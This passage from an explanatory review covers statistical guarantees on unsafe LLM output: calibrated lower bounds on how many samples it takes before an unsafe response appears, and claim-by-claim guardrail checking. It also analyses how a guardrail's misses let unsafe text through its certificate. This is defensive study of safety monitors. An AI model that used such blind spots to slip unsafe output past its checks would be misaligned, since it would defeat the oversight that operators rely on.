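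The method allows any dependence within a run, but the runs must be independent of each other and come from the same source as future runs. The labelled runs include the judge's feedback and the generator's response to it, which recordings made without blocking leave out.

### How long until the first unsafe output

An operator may also want to know how many times a model can answer a prompt before it produces something unsafe. If each response is independently unsafe with probability 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 are all safe. But ten samples per prompt are too few to estimate such a small probability for each prompt, because they will rarely include an unsafe response.

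*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts, for each prompt, a lower bound on how many responses it takes to get an unsafe one. If the bound is 200, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the 200th. The bounds are meant to hold for at least 90% of future prompts, with high probability over the calibration data.

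The method trains a model to predict the number of responses from the prompt. It then samples responses to a separate set of calibration prompts and adjusts the predictions until the estimated share of bounds that fail is at most 10%. Many prompts produce no unsafe response before sampling stops, so the method uses techniques from survival analysis, which is also used for medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. To save computation, it samples responses for only a random subset of the prompts, up to a predicted point, and gives those prompts more weight to make up for the ones it skipped.

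Davidov and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 99,442 prompts, generating about 30 million responses. Their main method kept coverage close to the 90% target at every sampling budget they tried, while a simpler way of allocating samples failed at small budgets. The formal guarantee is somewhat below 90% because it subtracts an allowance for limited calibration data.

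The guarantee covers prompts as a whole, so an operator can't select those with the highest bounds and expect 90% of those bounds to hold. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied all the labels, so the results show how long the model takes to produce something the classifier flags, which may differ from what a person would call unsafe.

### Checking text claim by claim

A judge can also check a response while the model is still writing it. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a guardrail model checks the text at the end of each claim, which the system detects from signs such as a likely full stop or line break. If the guardrail isn't confident enough that the text is safe, the system deletes the latest claim and generates another. If the system gets stuck, it perturbs the model's stored internal state to encourage different text.

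The claim-by-claim method took about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 with additional caching, whereas generating ten complete responses and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds.

The certificate is an upper limit on the average risk of the finished responses. It is calculated from calibration prompts and holds with high probability. Kang and colleagues can also test several settings, correcting for the number tested, and certify those whose risk stays below a chosen level. On two sets of harmful requests, the risk stayed below the 10% target for every setting they evaluated.

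However, "risk" here means the guardrail's own estimate that a response is unsafe. If the guardrail confidently approves a dangerous response, that response counts as low-risk under the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality and that new kinds of request could invalidate it. To cover harm as people judge it, an operator could have reviewers label finished responses and apply the same kind of limit to those labels.

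Kang and colleagues also state that, under certain assumptions, their method produces the same mix of responses as discarding every response the guardrail rejects and starting again. This is not true in general, because the method replaces only the latest claim. Suppose a model uses each of two harmless openings half the time. Only 1% of continuations are safe after the first opening, and all are safe after the second. With a perfect guardrail, starting again after each rejection would leave the first opening in about 1% of accepted responses, but replacing only the continuation would leave it in half.

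The difference matters when the guardrail makes mistakes. If it misses 5% of unsafe continuations and passes all safe ones, 83% of the continuations it accepts after the first opening are unsafe. Since half of all responses begin with that opening, about 42% of finished responses would be unsafe. Restarting from the beginning would reduce that to about 5%.
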